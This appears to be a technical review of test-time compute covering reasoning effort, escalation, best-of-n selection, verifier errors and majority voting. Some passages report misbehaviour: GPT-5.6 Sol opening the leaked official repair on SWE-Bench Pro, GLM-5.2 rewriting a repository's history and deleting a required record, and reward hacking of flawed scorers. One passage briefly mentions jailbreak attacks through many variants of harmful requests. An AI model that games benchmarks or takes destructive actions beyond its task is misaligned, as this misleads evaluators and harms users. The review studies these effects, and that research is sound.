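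Average accuracy usually rose with effort. On AIME, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 75.7 percent at low effort to 96.7 at extra high, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.3 to 97.3. But models also failed some tasks at higher settings that they had solved at lower ones. When Inkling moved from low to medium on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five between high and extra high, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Every model lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between its lowest and highest settings.

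The paper acknowledges that chance alone would produce many such losses. If a model has a 50 percent chance of success on a task at both effort settings, one run at each will show a loss a quarter of the time and a gain equally often. Twenty such tasks would give about five losses and five gains even if effort had no effect.

As a check, Sun and colleagues analysed published results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, where five of the models had four runs per task. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Losses still appeared between every pair of neighbouring settings. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and extra high. Chance can still produce losses with four runs, since a task with a 16 percent success rate per run at both settings would count as lost about a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues found that the losses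 occurred at rates comparable to chance, so they don't claim that higher effort made those tasks harder. For a user with one run, choosing a higher setting does not guarantee solving a task that a lower setting would have solved.

The cost results are firmer. To separate the cost of extra effort from the benefit of solving more tasks, the team compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though typical multiples were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, extra high cost 2.5 times as much as low for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. Even on easy tasks, the higher settings cost far more than the lower settings that also solved them. OpenAI's guide describes its models as using fewer tokens on simpler tasks, which may hold within one setting.

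For agents, much of the extra cost came from input, because each model call reprocessed a growing history. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as the number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Switching reasoning off could be expensive for the same reason. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna always solved, it made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

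Higher effort also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to look up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained the software's later history, including the official repair, which Sol opened on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra high. The team removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the tasks again. Sol's success rate had risen from 61.4 percent at low effort to 77.3 percent at extra high in the original environment, but it was 59.1 percent at both levels in the corrected one. With only 44 tasks, each figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but much of the apparent benefit of reasoning probably came from finding the official repair. Kimi K3 still rose from 54.5 to 70.5 percent in the corrected environment, so the leak doesn't explain every gain.

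### Starting low and escalating

If a reliable check is available, an operator need not guess the right level in advance. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that they call naïve laddering, which starts at the lowest reasoning setting and retries once at the highest if an external check rejects the result. Its expected cost is c_low + (1 − p_low) · c_top, where p_low is the success rate at low effort. If the retry costs the same on average as any other top-effort run, the policy is cheaper than always using top effort when

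c_low < p_low · c_top

If top effort costs four times as much as low effort, for example, trying low effort first and rerunning only the failures at top effort saves money when low effort succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The break-even rate is somewhat higher in practice, because the tasks that low effort fails on tend to be the more expensive ones.

The median saving across models, compared with always using the highest setting, was 25.3 percent on AIME, 41.5 percent on GPQA and 15.5 percent on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks, but only four became cheaper. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0 to 84.3 percent while its cost fell by 30.5 percent, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88.3 percent more. Counting the user's waiting time as a cost, valued at the average American wage, improved the comparison for most models. For example, GPT-5.6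 Terra's saving on Terminal-Bench grew from 4.8 to 19.5 percent.

The success rates need careful reading. The team calculated them from runs it had already recorded, and counted a task as solved if either the low or the high run had solved it. Escalation therefore could not score below top effort, whatever the models did. It also gets two attempts where top effort gets one. A fairer comparison gives every policy a second attempt after a failure, as the team did with the DeepSWE runs:

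| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per task. "Top" is extra high for the first four models and max for GLM-5.2, whose lowest reasoning setting is high. For every model, two attempts at top effort solved more tasks than escalation did. For Sol, escalation lowered the success rate by 3 points and the cost by 37 percent, which many operators would accept. For Luna, it lowered the success rate by 13.5 points and the cost by 28 percent, since low effort almost never succeeded.

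The policy depends entirely on having a way to check answers. A software team with a good test suite has one, but the AIME and GPQA results rely on the benchmarks' answer keys. On a multiple-choice question with four options, such a check helps even a model that guesses at random, raising its success rate from 25 to about 44 percent if the second guess is independent of the first. Without a check, the right level has to be predicted from the task description. When the models chose their own settings this way, they did not consistently do better than a random choice. This also matters for dividing a budget across many questions.

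### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Wrong traces are often longer than right ones, but this alone doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard questions lead to both long traces and errors. An experiment has to change the length while keeping the questions the same. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) did this with tasks designed to mislead models that reason for longer. Some tasks required a simple count but included irrelevant numbers. For example, a model might be told that it has an apple and an orange, with a 61 percent probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and then be asked how many fruits it has. Other tasks involved making predictions from data with misleading features or solving logic puzzles with many constraints. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. Claude models of that time were increasingly distracted by the irrelevant details,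 while OpenAI's o-series models resisted them but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem.

Because researchers built these tasks to expose inverse scaling, a fall in accuracy as computation rises, the tasks show that it can happen but not how common it is. Newer evidence from broader tests suggests that more effort usually helps a little and sometimes hurts. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, placed models in small teams where a scripted colleague caused some difficulty, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut. Moving from default to high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. High effort cost 1.0 to 4.8 times as much as default.

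Some of the curves measured by Sun and colleagues also fall. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 80.9 percent of tasks at high effort and 73.0 percent at max. Inkling did best with reasoning off, at 42.7 percent, compared with 29.2 percent at medium and 37.1 percent at max. With one run on each of 89 tasks, differences of this size could partly be luck. An agent can also score lower at higher effort because it hits a time or cost limit, even if nothing is wrong with its reasoning, so "overthinking" may be the wrong word for these drops. Terminal-Bench stops an agent after a fixed time, so a slower agent can fail because it didn't finish. The scoring of SWE-Bench Pro counted any run that cost over $5 as a failure, even if its repair worked.

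Sometimes the extra work causes the damage. In a Terminal-Bench task about removing secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at max effort than at a lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record the task required it to keep. The lower-effort run passed. Sun and colleagues found that all eight models checked their work more at higher effort on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, whether they passed or failed the task. A model's own check may test something different from what the user needs.

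### Past the lengths used in training

If a developer trains a model with traces of up to 100,000 tokens, letting it reason for a million may or may not improve its answers. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls continued improvement beyond the amounts of computation used in training "compute extrapolation". He thinks there is good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve past their training maximum, and that developers began to overcome this limit only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

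A literal maximum would be a poor reference point, since one enormous task in training could raise it without teaching the model much. Tillman instead uses a threshold N, chosen so that 99 percent of the training computation goes to tasks that use at most N each. Performance beyond N then has two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope p compares actual progress with the progress that the earlier part of the curve would predict:

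actual performance at C = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

Here f is a curve fitted to results at or below N, and C is an amount of computation larger than N. Suppose the model scores 60 percent at N and the fitted curve predicts 70 percent at 10N. If the model actually scores 66 percent at 10N, p is 0.6. A value of 1 means the old trend continues unchanged, and a value of 0 means the extra computation adds nothing.

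A user can't calculate either measure for a commercial model, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used per training task. The user can still measure accuracy at increasing lengths and see where it flattens, but can't tell whether that point is inside or outside the training range. Budget forcing doesn't show this either. Adding "Wait" can make s1-32B continue past the point where it would have stopped on a question, but the resulting trace may still be shorter than the longest traces in its training data.

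Tillman expects both the ceiling and the slope to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and coordinating several agents. If he is right, the point where a 2025 model's curve flattened is weak evidence of where a newer model's curve will flatten, and a safety test at an ordinary budget could miss what the same model can do with a much larger budget.

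## Best-of-n sampling and how to pick the winner

Longer reasoning puts the whole budget into one trace, whereas best-of-n sampling divides it among n. Its chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(some trace is right) × P(a right one is picked, given that there is one)

Drawing more samples can lower the chance that the verifier picks a correct answer, even though it never lowers the chance that the samples include one.

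### Coverage

Coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, since n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the running example, seven samples give a coverage of 0.998 on the easier question and 0.972 on the harder one. With a perfect verifier, accuracy would equal coverage, and best-of-n would need fewer samples than a vote. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the right answer is more probable than the most common wrong one by a margin Δ, best-of-n with such a verifier needs on the order of 1/Δ samples, while a vote needs on the order of 1/Δ².

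*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02 percent of CodeContests programming problems with one attempt, but found at least one correct solution for 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, a DeepSeek model went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43 percent. A repair counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's grading tests, which a developer with a new bug usually does not have.

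To estimate coverage, researchers draw a bank of N samples for each question, count the right ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no right answer. With one right sample in a bank of ten, half of the five-sample subsets contain it, so pass@5 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.41. Averaged over many banks, the subset formula gives the true coverage, while the simpler formula gives too low a value because it is concave in p, so random error in p lowers the average. The subset formula works only for k up to N. At k = N it gives each question either 0 or 1, so a bank should be much larger than the largest k of interest.

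Coverage gives credit for lucky guesses. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Hariri and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 45.03 percent and a pass@80 of 81.94 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at high effort. Random guessing among ten options would give a pass@80 of 99.98 percent. In mathematics, a trace can be a false positive, reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic and manual grading and finds a gap between them at every n, with more false positives on harder benchmarks.

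### Why average coverage rises slowly

On one question with p = 0.5, each extra sample halves the chance that all of them fail, and ten samples bring it down to 0.1 percent. Averages over a benchmark improve far more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage c after k samples often followed the curve log c ≈ a·kᵇ, with both constants negative. When coverage is high, −log c is nearly equal to the share of failures, which therefore falls as a power of k, and each tenfold increase in samples reduces it by the same factor.

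Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential improvement on every question can produce a power law on average. After k samples, the model has almost certainly solved any question whose p is well above 1/k, so the remaining failures come mostly from questions with p below about 1/k. How fast the average improves therefore depends on how many questions have a very small p. If the density of questions near p = 0 behaves like C·pᵇ⁻¹, with b now positive, then for large k

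average failure ≈ C · Γ(b) · k⁻ᵇ

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. The paper also proves the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this shape.

With b = 0.5 and C = 0.5, average failure is about 8.9 percent after 100 samples and 0.89 percent after 10,000, so removing nine tenths of the failures takes a hundred times as many samples. The shape of the density also explains an exception. In a study that tried to make models break their safety rules by varying each harmful request many times, the attacks' average failure rate against Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the sampling limit, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

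A forecast based on the average score can therefore be far too high. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27 percent of a set of 128 competition problems on a single attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96 percent of them. The measured success rates give 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). Adding a different model helps less than expected, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on this set gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

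### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a verifier passes a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, judging each sample independently. The decoder returns a random sample from those that pass, and nothing if none does. One sample is both right and passed with probability a = t·p, and it passes at all with probability s = t·p + f·(1 − p). At least one of n samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and any passing sample is right with probability a/s. Iyengar multiplies the two:

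accuracy = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so accuracy approaches a ceiling of a/s. If the verifier passes every right answer, this ceiling is p / (p + (1 − p)f). In the running example with f = 0.2, it is 0.882 for the easier question and 0.769 for the harder one.

| Samples | Easier, perfect verifier | Harder, perfect verifier | Easier, f = 0.2 | Harder, f = 0.2 |
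|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.882 | 0.765 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.769 |

Seven samples come within half a point of the ceiling on both questions, so any larger gain has to come from a better verifier or a better model.

Rejecting right answers does less lasting harm than passing wrong ones. If a stricter verifier passed only half of the right answers but just 5 percent of the wrong ones, its ceiling on the harder question would be 0.870, compared with 0.769 for the lenient verifier. But it would return a right answer only 20 percent of the time with a single sample, and it would need at least nine samples to beat the lenient one. Iyengar found the same pattern with a language model that judged software repairs on SWE-Bench Verified. With one attempt per task, returning only repairs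 that the model rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because it discarded right repairs and had no others to return. The best policy used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more.

The ceiling applies to each question separately, so an overall error rate can mislead. Suppose a verifier passes every wrong answer on a fifth of questions like the harder one, and none on the rest. Its overall f is still 0.2, but average accuracy with seven samples is 0.858 instead of 0.765. Accuracy is 0.972 on four fifths of the questions and 0.4 on the others, where drawing more samples doesn't help because the verifier passes everything.

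In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how accurate resampling can get on coding problems when the verifier is imperfect. They used the standard HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge whether programs were actually correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. In several cases, even unlimited attempts by a weaker model could not match the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o, because the weaker model's passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones.

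Iyengar reports a trend that looks like the opposite. On HumanEval, 1.5 percent of the small Vicuna-7B model's wrong programs passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31 percent of GPT-4o's. The two results are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass. About 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with only 3 percent of the strong model's. The strong model's few errors are probably near misses that a short test suite doesn't catch, so an operator who upgrades the model has to measure f again.

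A wrong answer can also be worse than none, for instance when it puts a hidden bug into a product. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong one −4. Trying again is then worthwhile only on questions where more than 80 percent of the passing answers are right. With f = 0.2, only the easier question meets this condition. The average value across the two questions peaks at four samples and then falls, even if computation is free, because by then the easier question nearly always has a passing answer and most of the new ones are for the harder question. Stroebl and colleagues found curves of this kind on HumanEval, where the best number of attempts was often below ten. It was sometimes zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger than the reward for a right one.

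### Asking the verifier again

Taking the majority of several calls to a verifier would remove most of its errors if they were random. Iyengar tested this with eight language models acting as judges of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers. On 500 competition mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one call to a random judge with the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for right answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong ones. Final accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, however, using the majority of nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy with 64 samples.

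Taking the majority of several calls makes the more common verdict on an answer more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that a single call accepts a right and a wrong answer, and T₉ and F₉ the chances for the majority of nine. Nine calls raise the ceiling only if F₉/T₉ is lower than F₁/T₁, and they lower it if F₉/T₉ is higher. An operator can check this on a few dozen labelled questions before paying for nine times as many calls.

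Running several different checks may be more useful than repeating one. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, consider answers that must pass several checks, such as numerical consistency and logical validity, which use different amounts of the verification budget. One failure rules an answer out, and accepting it requires evidence on every check. Their algorithm uses the results so far to estimate which answer will take the least budget to confirm, then spends the next call on whichever of that answer's unsettled checks has had the least testing relative to what it needs. With the same verification budget, it confirmed more good answers than the methods they compared it with.

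### Why a flawed score gets worse with more samples

Many verifiers return a score instead of a pass or fail. A reward model, for example, is a network that learns to predict how good an answer is from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest-scoring samples. That share can be low even if the score works well on ordinary samples.

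Suppose that on the harder question, 40 percent of samples are right and score 0.8, 58 percent are wrong and score 0, and the remaining 2 percent are wrong but have some feature that earns them a score of 1. Given one right and one wrong sample, the scorer ranks the right one higher almost 97 percent of the time. Best-of-n succeeds if the n samples include at least one right answer and no wrong answer that scores 1. The probability of this is 0.98ⁿ − 0.58ⁿ.

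| Samples | Accuracy | Chance of an overrated sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 84.8% | 11.4% |
| 16 | 72.4% | 27.6% |
| 64 | 27.4% | 72.6% |

Accuracy peaks at six samples and, from 46 samples on, is lower than with a single sample, even though the verifier's average score for the returned answer keeps rising.

The usual measure of how far selection shifts a model's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under plain sampling, then average this over the answers that best-of-n returns. To calculate it, replace each score by its rank v, the share of the model's outputs that score lower. If ties never occur, the rank of one sample is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n·vⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

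∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n

Real models can write the same text twice, so the true value is lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the integral is an upper bound. With natural logarithms, this bound is 1.09 for 7 samples, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000.

This average shift grows slowly, but selection can make a particular output up to n times as probable as before. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show what this does to errors in the score. Let ε² be the score's average squared error on ordinary samples. If the outputs with the largest errors become n times as probable, the average squared error on the returned answers can reach n·ε². Leaving out constants, and with true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-n falls short of a good alternative policy by at most about

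C · log(1/ε) / n + √n · ε

C is large when the model rarely writes the answers that the alternative policy would give. More samples reduce the left-hand term, because good answers are more likely to appear, but increase the right-hand term, because badly overrated answers are also more likely to appear. The paper also constructs cases where the loss grows in proportion to √n·ε, up to logarithmic factors. The best n depends on C and ε for the given question, and an operator seldom knows either.

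*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) first made this rise and fall well known. Its experiments replaced human judgement with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose preferences were used to train other reward models. When best-of-n picked winners by a trained model's score, increasing n first raised the gold score, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then lowered it.

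More preference data allows a larger n, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse a simplified model in which answer quality follows a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the possible gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. In this model, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 percent. In their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the square root of log M fitted the results better than the alternatives they tried. Since K is about log n, this suggests that n should grow no faster than the number of relevant comparisons, though it doesn't give a value of n for a particular system.

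### Safer ways to use a score

The simplest remedy is to use fewer samples. In the example with overrated answers, six samples would be enough, but the best number varies with the question and the scorer, so any single n is a compromise.

Soft best-of-n picks a sample at random but favours those with higher scores, so one extreme score doesn't determine the result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this rule along with Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. The paper finds the same rise and fall in true quality for a broad class of such methods, and introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the setting where quality peaks. Softer selection still needs tuning because too much randomness loses the information in the scores.

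Huang and colleagues propose a rule that limits how much a high score can count. Each output gets the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β controls the caution and the program sets λ so that the average weight is 1. It then returns an output with probability proportional to its weight. With β = 0.2 in the example, λ is 0.33, a right sample has a weight of 2.33 and an overrated one 3.33. The overrated samples therefore make up 6.7 percent of the returned answers instead of 2, and accuracy settles at 93.3 percent however large n becomes. The choice of β matters a good deal, since accuracy is only about 58 percent at β = 1 and 57 percent at β = 0.01.

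In their experiments, the cautious rule had a clear benefit with a weak scorer but little with better ones. On GSM8K, using a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 8,192 answers lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini by 5.6 percent relative to a single sample, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the cautious rule by 12.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favours the cautious rule because it used the best β for each case, whereas best-of-n had to use all 8,192 samples.

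Weighting votes by score also protects against a rare overrated trace, because that trace then has to outweigh many others. On the harder question, with many samples, a plain vote fails because 60 percent of samples give the wrong answer, and picking the top score fails because the overrated 2 percent score highest. A score-weighted vote succeeds because, per 100 samples, the right answer collects 40 × 0.8 = 32 points and the wrong one collects 2 × 1 = 2.

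Hariri and colleagues describe two further combinations. Best-of-Majority discards answers with few votes before comparing scores. This helps when the overrated answers are rare, but on the harder question it would keep the wrong answer, because most samples give it. Majority-of-the-Bests draws many small groups from the same bank, applies best-of-n to each and returns the most frequent winner. With groups of six, the right answer would win about 85 percent of the groups and almost certainly the final count. This makes a large bank useful without letting its most extreme score determine the answer.

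### How much selection loses in practice

Brown and colleagues showed early on how far coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can exceed the accuracy of the chosen answers. When the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on competition mathematics rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. Over the same range, the best method of choosing by vote or reward model raised accuracy only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

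Hariri and colleagues measured newer reasoning models. They collected 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to 120 competition problems, then applied different selection rules to the same answers, so no rule benefited from luckier samples. Median coverage rose from 56.49 percent with one sample to 82.08 percent with 80. The configuration with the best single-attempt accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, gave these results:

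| What is measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 75.56% |
| Coverage with 80 samples (pass@80) | 91.67% |
| Plurality vote over 80 | 78.33% |
| Highest total log-probability of 80 | 77.50% |
| Highest mean log-probability per token of 80 | 65.83% |
| All 80 samples right | 43.33% |

The vote captured about a sixth of the possible gain. Choosing by mean log-probability, the model's average confidence in its own tokens, scored almost 10 points lower than taking one answer at random. Total log-probability falls with every token added, so it favours short traces. Taking the mean removes that penalty, and a long trace full of predictable text can then score well whether or not its reasoning is sound. A grading model given the reference answers reached 89.17 percent, so nearly all of the gap came from failing to recognise correct answers among the samples.

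Their later banks used a stronger verifier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 186 problems from five competitions held in 2025 and 2026. It rated one answer at a time, without the reference solution, on understanding of the problem, reasoning and support for the conclusion.

| Model that wrote the answers | Pass@80 | Accuracy with the verifier's choice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.62% | 86.56% | 8.06 |
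| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.58% | 58.06% | 14.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.94% | 75.81% | 16.13 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.55% | 81.72% | 11.83 |

The decoder returned a wrong answer on 8 to 16 percent of the problems even though the bank contained a right one. These figures don't account for the compute used by the 80 verifier calls per problem. The verifier was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when its own model wrote them. It scored a right answer above a wrong one 74 percent of the time for Qwen3.6's answers and 88 percent of the time for gpt-oss's.

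Such pairwise figures can overstate how well a verifier picks winners, because they include pairs of answers to different questions. A verifier that scores all answers to easy questions high and all answers to hard ones low will rank many pairs correctly, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same question. For the judge of software repairs, Iyengar found that the figure was 79 percent over all pairs but 75 percent over pairs from the same task.

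### Choosing n and a verifier

The best verifier depends on the task. Iyengar compared the language-model judges with Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. On the mathematics problems, choosing answers by the Weaver score gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43 percent, below the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge call.

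An operator can choose n, the selection rule and the verifier by running a pilot on typical questions with known answers. The program draws perhaps 32 samples for each question and records whether each sample is correct and how each candidate verifier scores it. It then draws random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more of these samples, applies each selection rule to them, and plots the accuracy of the returned answers beside pass@n and the total compute, including verifier calls. The best n is where accuracy peaks, or where further gains no longer justify the extra compute. An operator who tries many combinations should confirm the winner on questions outside the pilot, since the best of many noisy results is partly luck.

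Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits the accuracy formulas to such a pilot, so it can predict results for more samples than the bank contains. On new questions in mathematics, science, programming and software repair, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model or always making the most judge calls, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. In one mathematics test, the largest error in predicted accuracy averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen set-up was only 0.54 points from the best because most of the error affected all the options equally. A pilot of this size is therefore more reliable for choosing an option than for predicting its accuracy.

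Extending a curve beyond the pilot by eye or with a power law is risky when the verifier makes mistakes, because accuracy flattens at the ceiling while coverage keeps growing. In simulations with up to 8,192 samples, a power law fitted to the pilot's accuracy was off by 7.6 points on average, while SPLIT was off by 1.9.

Once a system is running, the clearest sign that selection is failing is that accuracy on labelled questions stays flat or falls while pass@n rises. If the winning score keeps climbing without any gain in accuracy, selection is probably exploiting flaws in the scorer, as Huang and colleagues saw with their weakest reward model. Some signs can be seen without labels. If a question has only one right answer and the verifier passes two different ones, at least one of the passes is false, so the frequency of such conflicts gives a minimum for the verifier's errors. If winners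 get longer or share an odd formatting habit as n grows, the score probably rewards that feature. Manual checks should cover the returned answers rather than a random sample of all answers, because the errors that matter are concentrated among the winners.

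## Self-consistency and when voting works

Self-consistency returns the answer that the model gives most often, so it only needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, whereas best-of-n needs a verifier. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a replacement for greedy decoding.

### The procedure

1. Draw n traces for the question at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each trace.
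3. Convert the answers to a common form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.
4. Discard traces with no readable answer and count the rest.
5. Return the most frequent answer, using a tie rule and a fallback fixed in advance.

The third step can decide the result. Suppose seven traces answer 1/2, 1/2, 0.5, 0.5, 2, 2 and 2. The right answer has four votes, but a program that compares the raw text counts 1/2 and 0.5 separately and returns 2. Discarding unreadable traces can also bias the vote towards answers that the model reaches quickly, because the length limit mostly cuts off long traces.

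The rule for breaking ties must not depend on the correct answer. For example, it could choose the tied answer that appeared first. The choice of rule matters most with few samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that switching between alphabetical and random tie-breaking changed accuracy only in the third decimal place on multiple-choice questions with up to 64 samples.

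In the original experiments, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5 percent on GSM8K with a single greedy trace and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 traces, which generated roughly 40 times as much text. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 traces, which give most of the gain. They also compared two ways of varying the attempts, sampling and reordering the prompt. With LaMDA-137B, 40 sampled traces reached 27.7 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for 40 greedy answers to reordered prompts and 17.1 percent for a single greedy answer.

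### What a vote converges to

As the number of samples n grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore converges to the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. The right answer can win without a majority, since an answer with a probability of 40 percent eventually beats three wrong answers at 20 percent each. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives a fact-checking example where the right answer had a probability of 34 percent and one wrong answer had 56 percent, so more votes made the wrong result more certain.

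The running example has only two possible answers per question, so with an odd number of votes the right one wins if it gets more than half:

accuracy = Σ (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k above n/2

| Votes | Easier question (p = 0.6) | Harder question (p = 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.500 |
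| 15 | 0.787 | 0.213 | 0.500 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Voting over seven samples uses seven times the computation of one attempt and does not change the average score. A perfect verifier would score 0.985 on average with the same seven samples, because they usually include a correct answer.

Bahuguna measured these opposite effects on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3 to 31.3 percent but lowered the chance on 65.7 percent of the questions. The averages rose because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting can add 60 points on a question where the right answer is the most common one, at 40 percent of samples, but can remove only 20 points where a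 wrong answer is more common and the right one has 20 percent. Some of the losses were also very small, such as a fall from 2 percent to zero.

With unlimited votes, accuracy equals the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that an adaptive sampler reaches this limit if its cap on samples is high enough and its stopping rule is strict enough, provided that no two answers tie for first place. An operator can raise the limit by changing the model, prompt or temperature, but not by improving the stopping rule.

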